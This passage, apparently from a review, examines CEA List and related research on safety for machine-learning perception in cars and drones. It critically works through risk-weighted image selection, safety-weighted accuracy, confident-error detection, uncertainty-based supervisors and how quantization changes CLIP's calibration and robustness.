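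This criticality score begins with a question about severity. The annotator estimates how a misclassification of the traffic light would affect the risk of an accident, choosing from negligible, light, severe and fatal. Negligible counts as zero and ends the questions. Otherwise the annotator says whether anything visible might interfere with recognising the light, such as bad weather or an obstructed camera, and identifies each such factor. An expert has given every factor an exposure value, which the annotator doesn't see. The score is

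criticality = (Σ f_k · e_k) · s

where f_k is 1 if factor *k* is present and 0 if it is not, e_k is its exposure value, and s is the severity. The paper gives no numerical values apart from zero for negligible. The values in this table are invented: severity is 1 for light, 2 for severe and 3 for fatal, and exposure is 2 for low sun, 2 for rain and 3 for a branch in front of the light.

| Image | Severity | Sum of exposure values | Criticality |
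|---|---|---|---|
| Red light at a busy crossing, low sun, branch in front | 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 15 |
| Green light on an empty road, rain | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red light at a busy crossing, clear view | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Light for a closed lane, rain | 0 | not asked | 0 |

The third image is scored too low. A mistake could kill a pedestrian, but the image scores no higher than a light that doesn't matter, because the annotator sees nothing that might cause a mistake. A low score is partly defensible, because risk combines severity with probability, clear pictures of red lights are plentiful, and a network probably learns them early. But an annotator who sees no disturbing factor has not shown that the probability of failure is zero. Annotators notice what would disturb a person, and neural networks also fail because of patterns that people don't notice. Adding a small base value to each sum would help.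 If it were 0.5, the clear red light would score 1.5 and the closed lane would still score 0.

In practice, people can rate an image only after something has selected it for them. The paper therefore proposes training two small additional models on the annotators' answers, one to predict ambiguity and one to predict severity for images that nobody has yet seen. These models would keep learning as new answers arrived. An "unfamiliarity buffer" would collect images that the models rate differently from people, while a "familiarity buffer" would hold a varied set that they already rate correctly, to stop them forgetting what they had learned earlier. When the unfamiliarity buffer filled up, the software would retrain the models on the images in both.

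According to the paper, errors in these small models would affect only the choice of images and would not directly change the traffic-light network's answers. But the small models may take their input from the network's intermediate layers. If the network has never learned to register a half-hidden pedestrian, a small model that gets its input only from those layers may well rate the scene as harmless.

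### Weighting accuracy by risk

Ordinary accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so the paper also proposes a safety-weighted version for judging the trained network. For each test image, a safety expert works out what hazardous situations a misclassification could cause and rates their severity and exposure. The expert then uses these ratings to read a SIL from 1 to 4 off a risk matrix. The formula is

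safety-weighted accuracy = Σ(sil_k · c_k) / Σ sil_k

where c_k is 1 if the network classified image *k* correctly and 0 if it did not. Suppose a network classifies nine SIL 1 images correctly and gets one SIL 4 image wrong. Its plain accuracy is 90 per cent, but its weighted accuracy is 9/13, or 69 per cent. If it had instead got the SIL 4 image right and one of the others wrong, the plain accuracy would be the same and the weighted accuracy would be 12/13, or 92 per cent. The measure does separate two networks that ordinary accuracy would rank as equals.

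Calling the weights SILs is harder to justify. A SIL belongs to a safety function, such as stopping the car at a red light, and a single image has no failure rate. The weights also don't follow the standard's scale. They count SIL 4 four times as much as SIL 1, while the standard makes it a thousand times stricter. With weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the first network's score would drop from 69 per cent to under 1 per cent. Neither score is correct, and a developer could change the ranking of two networks just by changing the scale.

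The paper describes safety as "a system-level concept" that strictly cannot be discussed for a component alone, and says that its risk assessment leaves out the rest of the car. How much a misread red light matters depends on whether the car has a map of the junction or can brake for crossing traffic in time, and no annotator can see that in a still image. The paper argues that one can still consider what a wrong label might lead to, and that engineers should adapt the score to the requirements from an earlier safety analysis of the system. That is reasonable if the score only decides which images people label first, but a weighted accuracy of 92 per cent would not show an assessor that any SIL had been met.

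### An experiment without results

The paper describes a planned experiment on traffic lights. In each round, the software would take a new portion of the unlabelled pool and send a fixed percentage of it to people. It would choose these images in one of six ways: at random, by uncertainty, by diversity, by ambiguity, by criticality, or by the average of the last four scores. The authors would then compare the resulting networks on safety-weighted accuracy, on how far their uncertainty had fallen, and on the F1-score, which balances false alarms against missed cases.

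The four scores in the average would first need a common scale, which the paper does not give. In the invented example above, a criticality of 15 would outweigh an entropy that cannot exceed 1. A further measure, "query relevance", compares the average score of the images that people label with that of the rest. The combined method picks the images with the highest average, so it should score best on this measure even if it does not improve the network. Rating ambiguity and severity also takes longer than naming a colour, so a fair test would give each method the same number of annotator hours rather than the same number of images.

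The group had not run the experiment when it published the plan, and it named a large trial with several volunteers as a next step. It does not appear to have published such a trial since. Its next paper on the subject, by Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2023), instead addressed how to detect errors that a model makes with confidence. It is therefore still an open question whether choosing images by risk produces a safer traffic-light classifier than choosing them by uncertainty alone.

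### What people can contribute

The proposal relies heavily on annotators, and the group had already examined the weaknesses of human help. In their 2021 review of human-in-the-loop training, Rajendran and colleagues concluded that people can be crucial to making learned components safer, but named three difficulties. The data people provide may differ from what the system meets in use. Keeping people involved throughout long training is expensive. People are also imperfect at handling unforeseen circumstances and working out safer ways to act.

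Active learning mainly addresses the cost, because people label only a fraction of the data. But Emami, Almeida and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* that cost has remained a bottleneck. For human error, the 2022 paper suggests comparing several annotators' answers, which exposes individual slips and biases but not a danger that everyone overlooks.

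The group's SafeAI 2022 paper applied human help to a car that learns to drive, a harder case than image classification. The car learns by trial and error, and this exploration can cause a collision on a real road. Rajendran and colleagues considered unrestricted exploration infeasible. They also considered bad human demonstrations dangerous, since the system would learn from those too.

The method has two phases. In the first, the system learns from recorded driving without trying any actions itself. Software picks out unusual samples, and a person decides whether each is an error or merely rare. A sharp swerve, for example, might be a driver's mistake or the right response to a child running into the road. The correct samples help train the driving policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions. The erroneous samples, together with a model of how the surroundings change, help train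 an anomaly predictor, which estimates whether an action is likely to lead to trouble.

The second phase is exploration, guided by those predictions. It has three variants, which differ in who acts when the predictor expects trouble. In safe self-exploration, the system picks the least risky of its own possible actions. In learning from intervention, it follows its own policy, and an "oracle", a trusted driver such as a human expert, can step in. In joint execution, the system and the oracle each have a policy, and control goes to whichever seems less risky at that moment. Self-exploration needs the least human time, but it depends entirely on the predictor, and even the least risky action available may be dangerous. An oracle adds a second judgement, but a human oracle must be able to react quickly enough for it to help.

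All three variants depend on errors that people have recognised in earlier data. If a dangerous manoeuvre resembles none of them, the predictor may give it a low score and the car may try it. Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous would avoid this but would also stop the car from exploring. Experiments are needed to show how well the method handles this trade-off, and Rajendran and colleagues listed safety, performance, data quality and quantity, and users' trust as the things to measure. They called this a position paper too, dblp lists it among the workshop's posters, and the presentation contained no results.

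## Detecting confident errors and managing risk in operation

A common way to monitor a neural network in use is to track its confidence in each prediction. If a traffic-light classifier rates an image as 40 per cent red and 38 per cent green, a monitor can raise an alarm and the car can slow down. But if the network rates a red light as 97 per cent green, the monitor raises no alarm. An input that a model gets wrong with high confidence is called an unknown unknown. Raising the alarm threshold above 97 per cent would catch this error, but it would also stop the car for many lights that the network reads correctly.

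*Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023), with Mraidha as last author, added a second signal. Its method, U3DAL, searches for inputs that differ from the network's training data but for which the network still gives confident predictions. This time the group ran an experiment.

### How U3DAL works

U3DAL reuses two scores from the group's 2022 proposal, entropy for the network's doubt and the Z-score for an image's distance from the training data. The images arrive one at a time, as they would from a car's camera, so the software must judge each one without seeing the next. It works as follows:

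1. Engineers train the network on a first set of labelled images, from which the software also calculates the means and standard deviations for the Z-score.
2. For each new image, the software calculates the entropy and the distance, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the range seen so far. For entropy, this is (E − E_min)/(E_max − E_min).
3. A selection rule decides whether a person should label the image. Labelled images collect in a buffer, and when it is full the software retrains the network and updates the means and standard deviations.
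4. After each round, the network can also serve as a detector. It flags an image if the rescaled entropy is below a threshold U and the rescaled distance is above a threshold D.

With U = 0.7 and D = 0.5, the method flags an image with entropy 0.1 and distance 0.8. It does not flag one with entropy 0.9 and distance 0.8, but an ordinary uncertainty monitor would. An image with entropy 0.1 and distance 0.2 passes both checks, so if the network is wrong about it, the error goes undetected. The method is "unsupervised" because people label only the object in each image, not whether the image is an unknown unknown.

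### The test on ImageNet-A

The researchers built a classifier for 15 kinds of object on MobileNet, a small network that suits phones. It started with 1,000 labelled photographs and could train on up to 4,000. For the anomaly set, they took 759 images of the same 15 classes from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs other researchers chose because well-known networks get them wrong. They compared U3DAL with two standard detectors. Local Outlier Factor flags points whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours, and Isolation Forest flags points that a few random cuts through the data can separate from the rest.

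The table shows how many of the 759 images each detector flagged after training on 4,000 images, for three ways of choosing what people label.

| Detector | Random choice | Choice by uncertainty | Choice by diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U3DAL | 122 | 108 | 104 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 33 | 35 | 44 |
| Isolation Forest | 23 | 38 | 44 |

U3DAL flagged the most images every time, but at best it flagged only 16 per cent of the set. The paper gives no false-alarm rate on ordinary images, so the comparison means little. A detector that flagged 16 per cent of all images at random would also find about 122 in this set. When dangerous images are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one image in 1,000 is an unknown unknown, and the detector flags 16 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others, about one alarm in 63 is genuine.

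The researchers also compared nine pairs of thresholds on the same 759 images. With random choice, the strictest pair (U = 0.5, D = 0.7) flagged 56 images and the loosest (U = 0.7, D = 0.5) flagged 122. They reported the loosest pair as the best configuration, but it had to flag at least as many images as the others because raising U or lowering D can only add flags. By the same measure, U = 1 and D = 0 would rank even higher, because that pair would flag almost every image.

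A threshold of 0.7 is also a loose standard for "confident". If the entropy range runs from no doubt to complete doubt, a network that divides probability equally among six of the 15 classes scores 0.66, and U3DAL treats it as confident. The published algorithm also doesn't check whether the network misclassified a flagged image. The network classified about 12 per cent of the anomaly set correctly, so some of the 122 may not be errors. Its accuracy on ordinary validation images was only 51.6 per cent, and a better classifier might have a different pattern of confident mistakes.

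The paper suggests that thresholds could work better if they adapted to changing data. According to dblp, the same four authors published a paper later in 2023 on adaptive thresholds for choosing training images from a stream.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

U3DAL can only find confident errors on unfamiliar images. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) warn against using unfamiliarity as a proxy for error. A network may correctly detect a pedestrian in an unusual coat and miss one who resembles thousands in its training set. They recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches, across every kind of threat a safety analysis identified. These threats include fog, an overturned truck, and a dog on the road when the network has no category for dogs.

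Their survey found no clear winner among the detection methods. Researchers evaluate the methods differently and get conflicting results. In an earlier comparison, several methods did poorly despite good results in their original papers. This is also a reason to be cautious about U3DAL, which has been tested once, on one network.

Newer work on unfamiliar inputs usually takes false alarms into account. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives results as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Its detectors scored between about 0.87 and 0.97 with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. These scores can't be compared with U3DAL's 16 per cent, because both the data and the measure differ. An engineer also can't work out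 from them how many false alarms to expect at the threshold a vehicle would use, or how many of the unfamiliar images led to wrong answers.

For a vehicle, it is more useful to know whether a warning precedes danger. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) examined this for drones, treating inconsistent steering commands as a sign of uncertainty, without inspecting the software that produced them. Up to 89 per cent of unsafe states showed this uncertainty, and up to 74 per cent of uncertain decisions led to unsafe states. Uncertainty is therefore a valuable warning, but at least 11 per cent of the unsafe states occurred without it.

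### Finding hazards from the operating conditions

Whether an error is dangerous depends on where the system is and what it is doing. Ollier, Razafindrabe and colleagues, including Mraidha, addressed this in a short 2022 paper on using the operational design domain to identify hazards. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* gives two examples of these domains. A slow shuttle might drive on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system might be limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

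Analysts can combine each function with each condition in the domain and ask what happens if the function fails there. For the shuttle, a missed pedestrian is an obvious hazard. The motorway system's domain doesn't include pedestrians, but a driver may get out of a broken-down car, and rain may start halfway through a journey. Hazards can therefore also arise when conditions move outside the domain, and the system needs a safe response when that happens.

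Such a list grows quickly. Five types of road, four kinds of weather, three light levels and four traffic densities give 240 combinations for each function, and some of them make no sense. An ontology, which is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they can relate, can help rule these out. If it records that snow needs low temperatures, software can discard a scenario with snow at 30 °C. According to *A pledge for safety-aware operational environment analysis*, most ontologies of road traffic serve verification and validation, although other engineering activities need the operational design domain too.

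Mraidha co-wrote two papers on ontologies in 2023, both with Ollier as first author. The first, on drones, proposed a design method that starts with the system's specification, moves on to threat analysis and ends with the requirements for an in-flight supervisor. Its ontology language describes a scenario through state variables, such as wind speed, so one description can cover many flights. The second, on analysing the dependability of automated systems, appeared at a conference on digital system design. The code of Papyrus, CEA List's modelling tool, now includes a language for the same purpose. Eclipse's *Ontology Language for Dependability of Automated Systems* gives examples of its use in specifying a system, identifying hazards and designing a runtime monitor.

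Describing hazards and monitoring rules in one language should help an assessor see why a rule exists. Ferreira and colleagues say that using hazard analysis to refine what a monitor checks is promising but unexplored for machine learning, and the CEA papers propose something close to it. But an ontology can only combine conditions that somebody put into it, so it narrows the search for hazards without covering those that arise from conditions nobody anticipated.

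### A supervisor's decision, followed through one image

Mraidha co-wrote the 2022 conference paper *Skeptical Dynamic Dependability Management for Automated Systems* with Arnez, Ollier and others. Dynamic dependability management means checking during operation that a system can still do its job at an acceptable risk, and changing its behaviour if it can't. "Skeptical" presumably refers to not assuming that the learned components' outputs are correct.

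A supervisor of this kind needs an estimate of uncertainty across the whole chain, from perception through planning to control. If perception passes on only its most likely result, the later stages treat a doubtful object as certain. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier frameworks for monitoring only perception. Its method passes perception's uncertainty on to the next component.

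Their example is a simulated drone that must fly through a series of gates without knowing where they are. It has no separate planner. One network condenses each camera image into ten numbers, and another turns those numbers into four speeds: forward, sideways, vertical and turning. *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation* (Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza, 2022) shows what happens when the camera sees two gates at once. Mraidha did not co-write either paper.

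The software runs the perception network 32 times on the image, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. This produces 32 slightly different descriptions of the scene. Each description goes to five separately trained control networks, giving 160 proposed commands. In the two-gate image, the proposals for sideways and turning speed form two peaks. Suppose half of them say 1 metre per second to the left and half say 1 metre per second to the right. Their average is zero, so the drone flies straight between the gates, possibly into an obstacle.

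The researchers therefore replaced averaging with a choice. For each control network they estimated the mutual information between its command *y* and the scene description *z*:

I(y; z) = E_z[KL(π(y | z) ‖ π(y))]

Here π(y | z) is the network's distribution of commands for one description, π(y) is its average distribution over all the descriptions, and KL measures how far the first is from the second. The result is zero if the network gives the same command for every description. The drone follows the network with the lowest result and uses the slowest of that network's peaks, together with the lowest predicted forward speed.

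With moderately displaced gates, the drone passed an average of 28.9 of 32 gates under this rule and 19.8 with averaging. With larger displacements, the figures were 23.1 and 9.2. The improvement is large, but the new rule also makes the drone fly more cautiously, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing a network from the effect of slowing down. A low mutual information also doesn't guarantee a good command, because the value would be zero for a control network whose output didn't depend on the scene.

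Passing on the perception network's uncertainty helped less. Under averaging, it raised the number of gates from 17.7 to 19.8 at the lower displacement and from 6.0 to 9.2 at the higher one. But it also raised the calibration error, the mismatch between stated and actual accuracy, from 0.0013 to 0.0070.

A supervisor can go further and take control away from the networks. CEA's *Improving Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Aerial Navigation* (2023) describes one from the European project COMP4DRONES. The project's engineers observed the networks' uncertainty in risky situations and based rules on these observations, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how values may change over time. A rule might require that the spread of proposed turning speeds never stays above a limit for more than half a second. Depending on which rules hold, the drone continues under the networks'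 control, hovers or lands. In the two-gate case, hovering prevents a collision but leaves the same two gates in view, so the drone also needs a way to stop hovering, such as landing after ten seconds.

The gate counts therefore measure how well the decision rule inside the controller works in simulation. COMP4DRONES showed how a supervisor can fit around it, but the full method, from hazard analysis to supervisor, is a proposal that the group illustrated on a drone. These rules also share the weakness of any uncertainty monitor, because they raise no alarm if the 160 proposals agree on the wrong gate. A distance check like U3DAL's could cover some of those cases, but the drone experiments did not include one.

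Other researchers have since strengthened the rule-checking. Besset, Dit Sandretto and Tillet (2025), in *Real-Time Guaranteed Monitoring for a Drone Using Interval Analysis*, check temporal-logic rules against ranges of possible positions, which allows real-time guarantees about the trajectory. These guarantees depend on a simplified model of how the drone moves and don't cover whether a camera network has recognised the gate.

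### What compression changes

Running a perception network 32 times for every image takes a lot of computing power for a small drone, and Arnez and colleagues named reducing computation and memory use as their next aim. A common way to shrink a network is quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. A 32-bit number can take billions of values, while an 8-bit number can take 256 and a 4-bit number can take 16.

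Engineers usually check that the smaller network is still accurate. In *Can Less Precise Be More Reliable?* (2025), Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, with Mraidha as last author, studied what else changes. They tested CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images and can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. The first version reported 4,560 evaluations. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, the expanded version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, reports more than 700,000.

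Calibration changed in both directions. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 80 per cent of the images to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. The usual error measure sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group *b* and N is the total. In the first version, models trained on OpenAI's original data were underconfident, and basic retraining with quantization cut their calibration error by 15 per cent on average. Models trained on LAION, a large public collection of web images, were overconfident, and the same treatment made them worse, even when they lost almost no accuracy. The ICML version attributes the difference to calibration before compression: poorly calibrated models tend to improve and well-calibrated ones tend to worsen. Part of this pattern is to be expected,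 since a model with almost no calibration error has little room to improve. With 8-bit numbers throughout, about 40 per cent of runs improved calibration and 8.5 per cent improved both calibration and accuracy.

The group also revised its finding on unfamiliar images. It first emphasised that a compressed model could detect them as well as before, or better, while its accuracy and calibration fell. In the larger study, accuracy and detection rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.994 over 466,000 results. If those results include models ruined by 4-bit compression, those models alone could produce much of the correlation, and it would barely change if accuracy and detection moved slightly in opposite directions in working models. Some models did become slightly better at detection after compression.

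Among 8-bit models that kept their accuracy, robustness to artificial noise, blur and weather effects rose by an average of 8.9 per cent relative to the original. In one test, severe blur reduced the accuracy of a 16-bit CLIP model by 35.6 percentage points and that of the 8-bit version by 30.7. But compressed models were slightly less robust to drawings, unusual styles and naturally difficult photographs, and relied more on misleading backgrounds, such as snow behind a wolf. The next table gives the percentage increase in the "relative spurious gap", which measures how much a model depends on an animal's usual surroundings. Activations, the values passed between layers, had 8 bits in every case.

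| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding a finished model | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Further training with rounding | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation and learned step sizes | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Bouguerra and colleagues attribute both the gains and the losses to rounding, which obscures features that vary only a little from image to image and so makes the model depend more on coarse shapes. This helps when noise or blur has already spoiled the detail, but hurts when detail is needed to distinguish the animal from its background. Rotating the internal values before rounding makes better use of the available steps and preserves more detail. The changes in the last row were not statistically significant at 8 and 6 bits.

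On a consumer graphics card, the 8-bit version ran in 15.7 milliseconds, compared with 120.9 for the original. Its file shrank from 302 to 118 megabytes, and its accuracy rose from 64.5 to 66.3 per cent. Much of the speedup came from better software, since a 16-bit version on the same optimised engine took 22.7 milliseconds.

Other 2026 work also suggests that compression can cause damage that accuracy scores don't show. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) used CLIP to find photographs that match a caption. After 4-bit compression, the top five photographs stayed the same in only 12 per cent of searches with one version of CLIP and 3 per cent with another. *The Rescue Effect* (2026) traced rounding errors through an 8-bit CLIP model and found that they accumulate from layer to layer. The benefit for blurred images may not carry over to other models.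 In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a 4-bit version of the model Qwen2.5-VL lost three percentage points under blur and the 16-bit version lost none, though the test used only 100 images.

Evidence from the full-size network therefore doesn't automatically apply to the one in the vehicle, and can make that network look better or worse than it is. Checking only that the network is still accurate on the vehicle's hardware would miss most of these changes. The team needs to repeat the tests of calibration, unfamiliar inputs and robustness on the compressed network, and to set its monitors again. Suppose a supervisor raises an alarm when confidence is below 80 per cent, and the full-size network gives red 73 per cent and green 27 per cent. If compression multiplies the scores behind these percentages by 1.5, red rises to 82 per cent. The answer is still red, so an accuracy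 test finds no difference, but the alarm no longer sounds.
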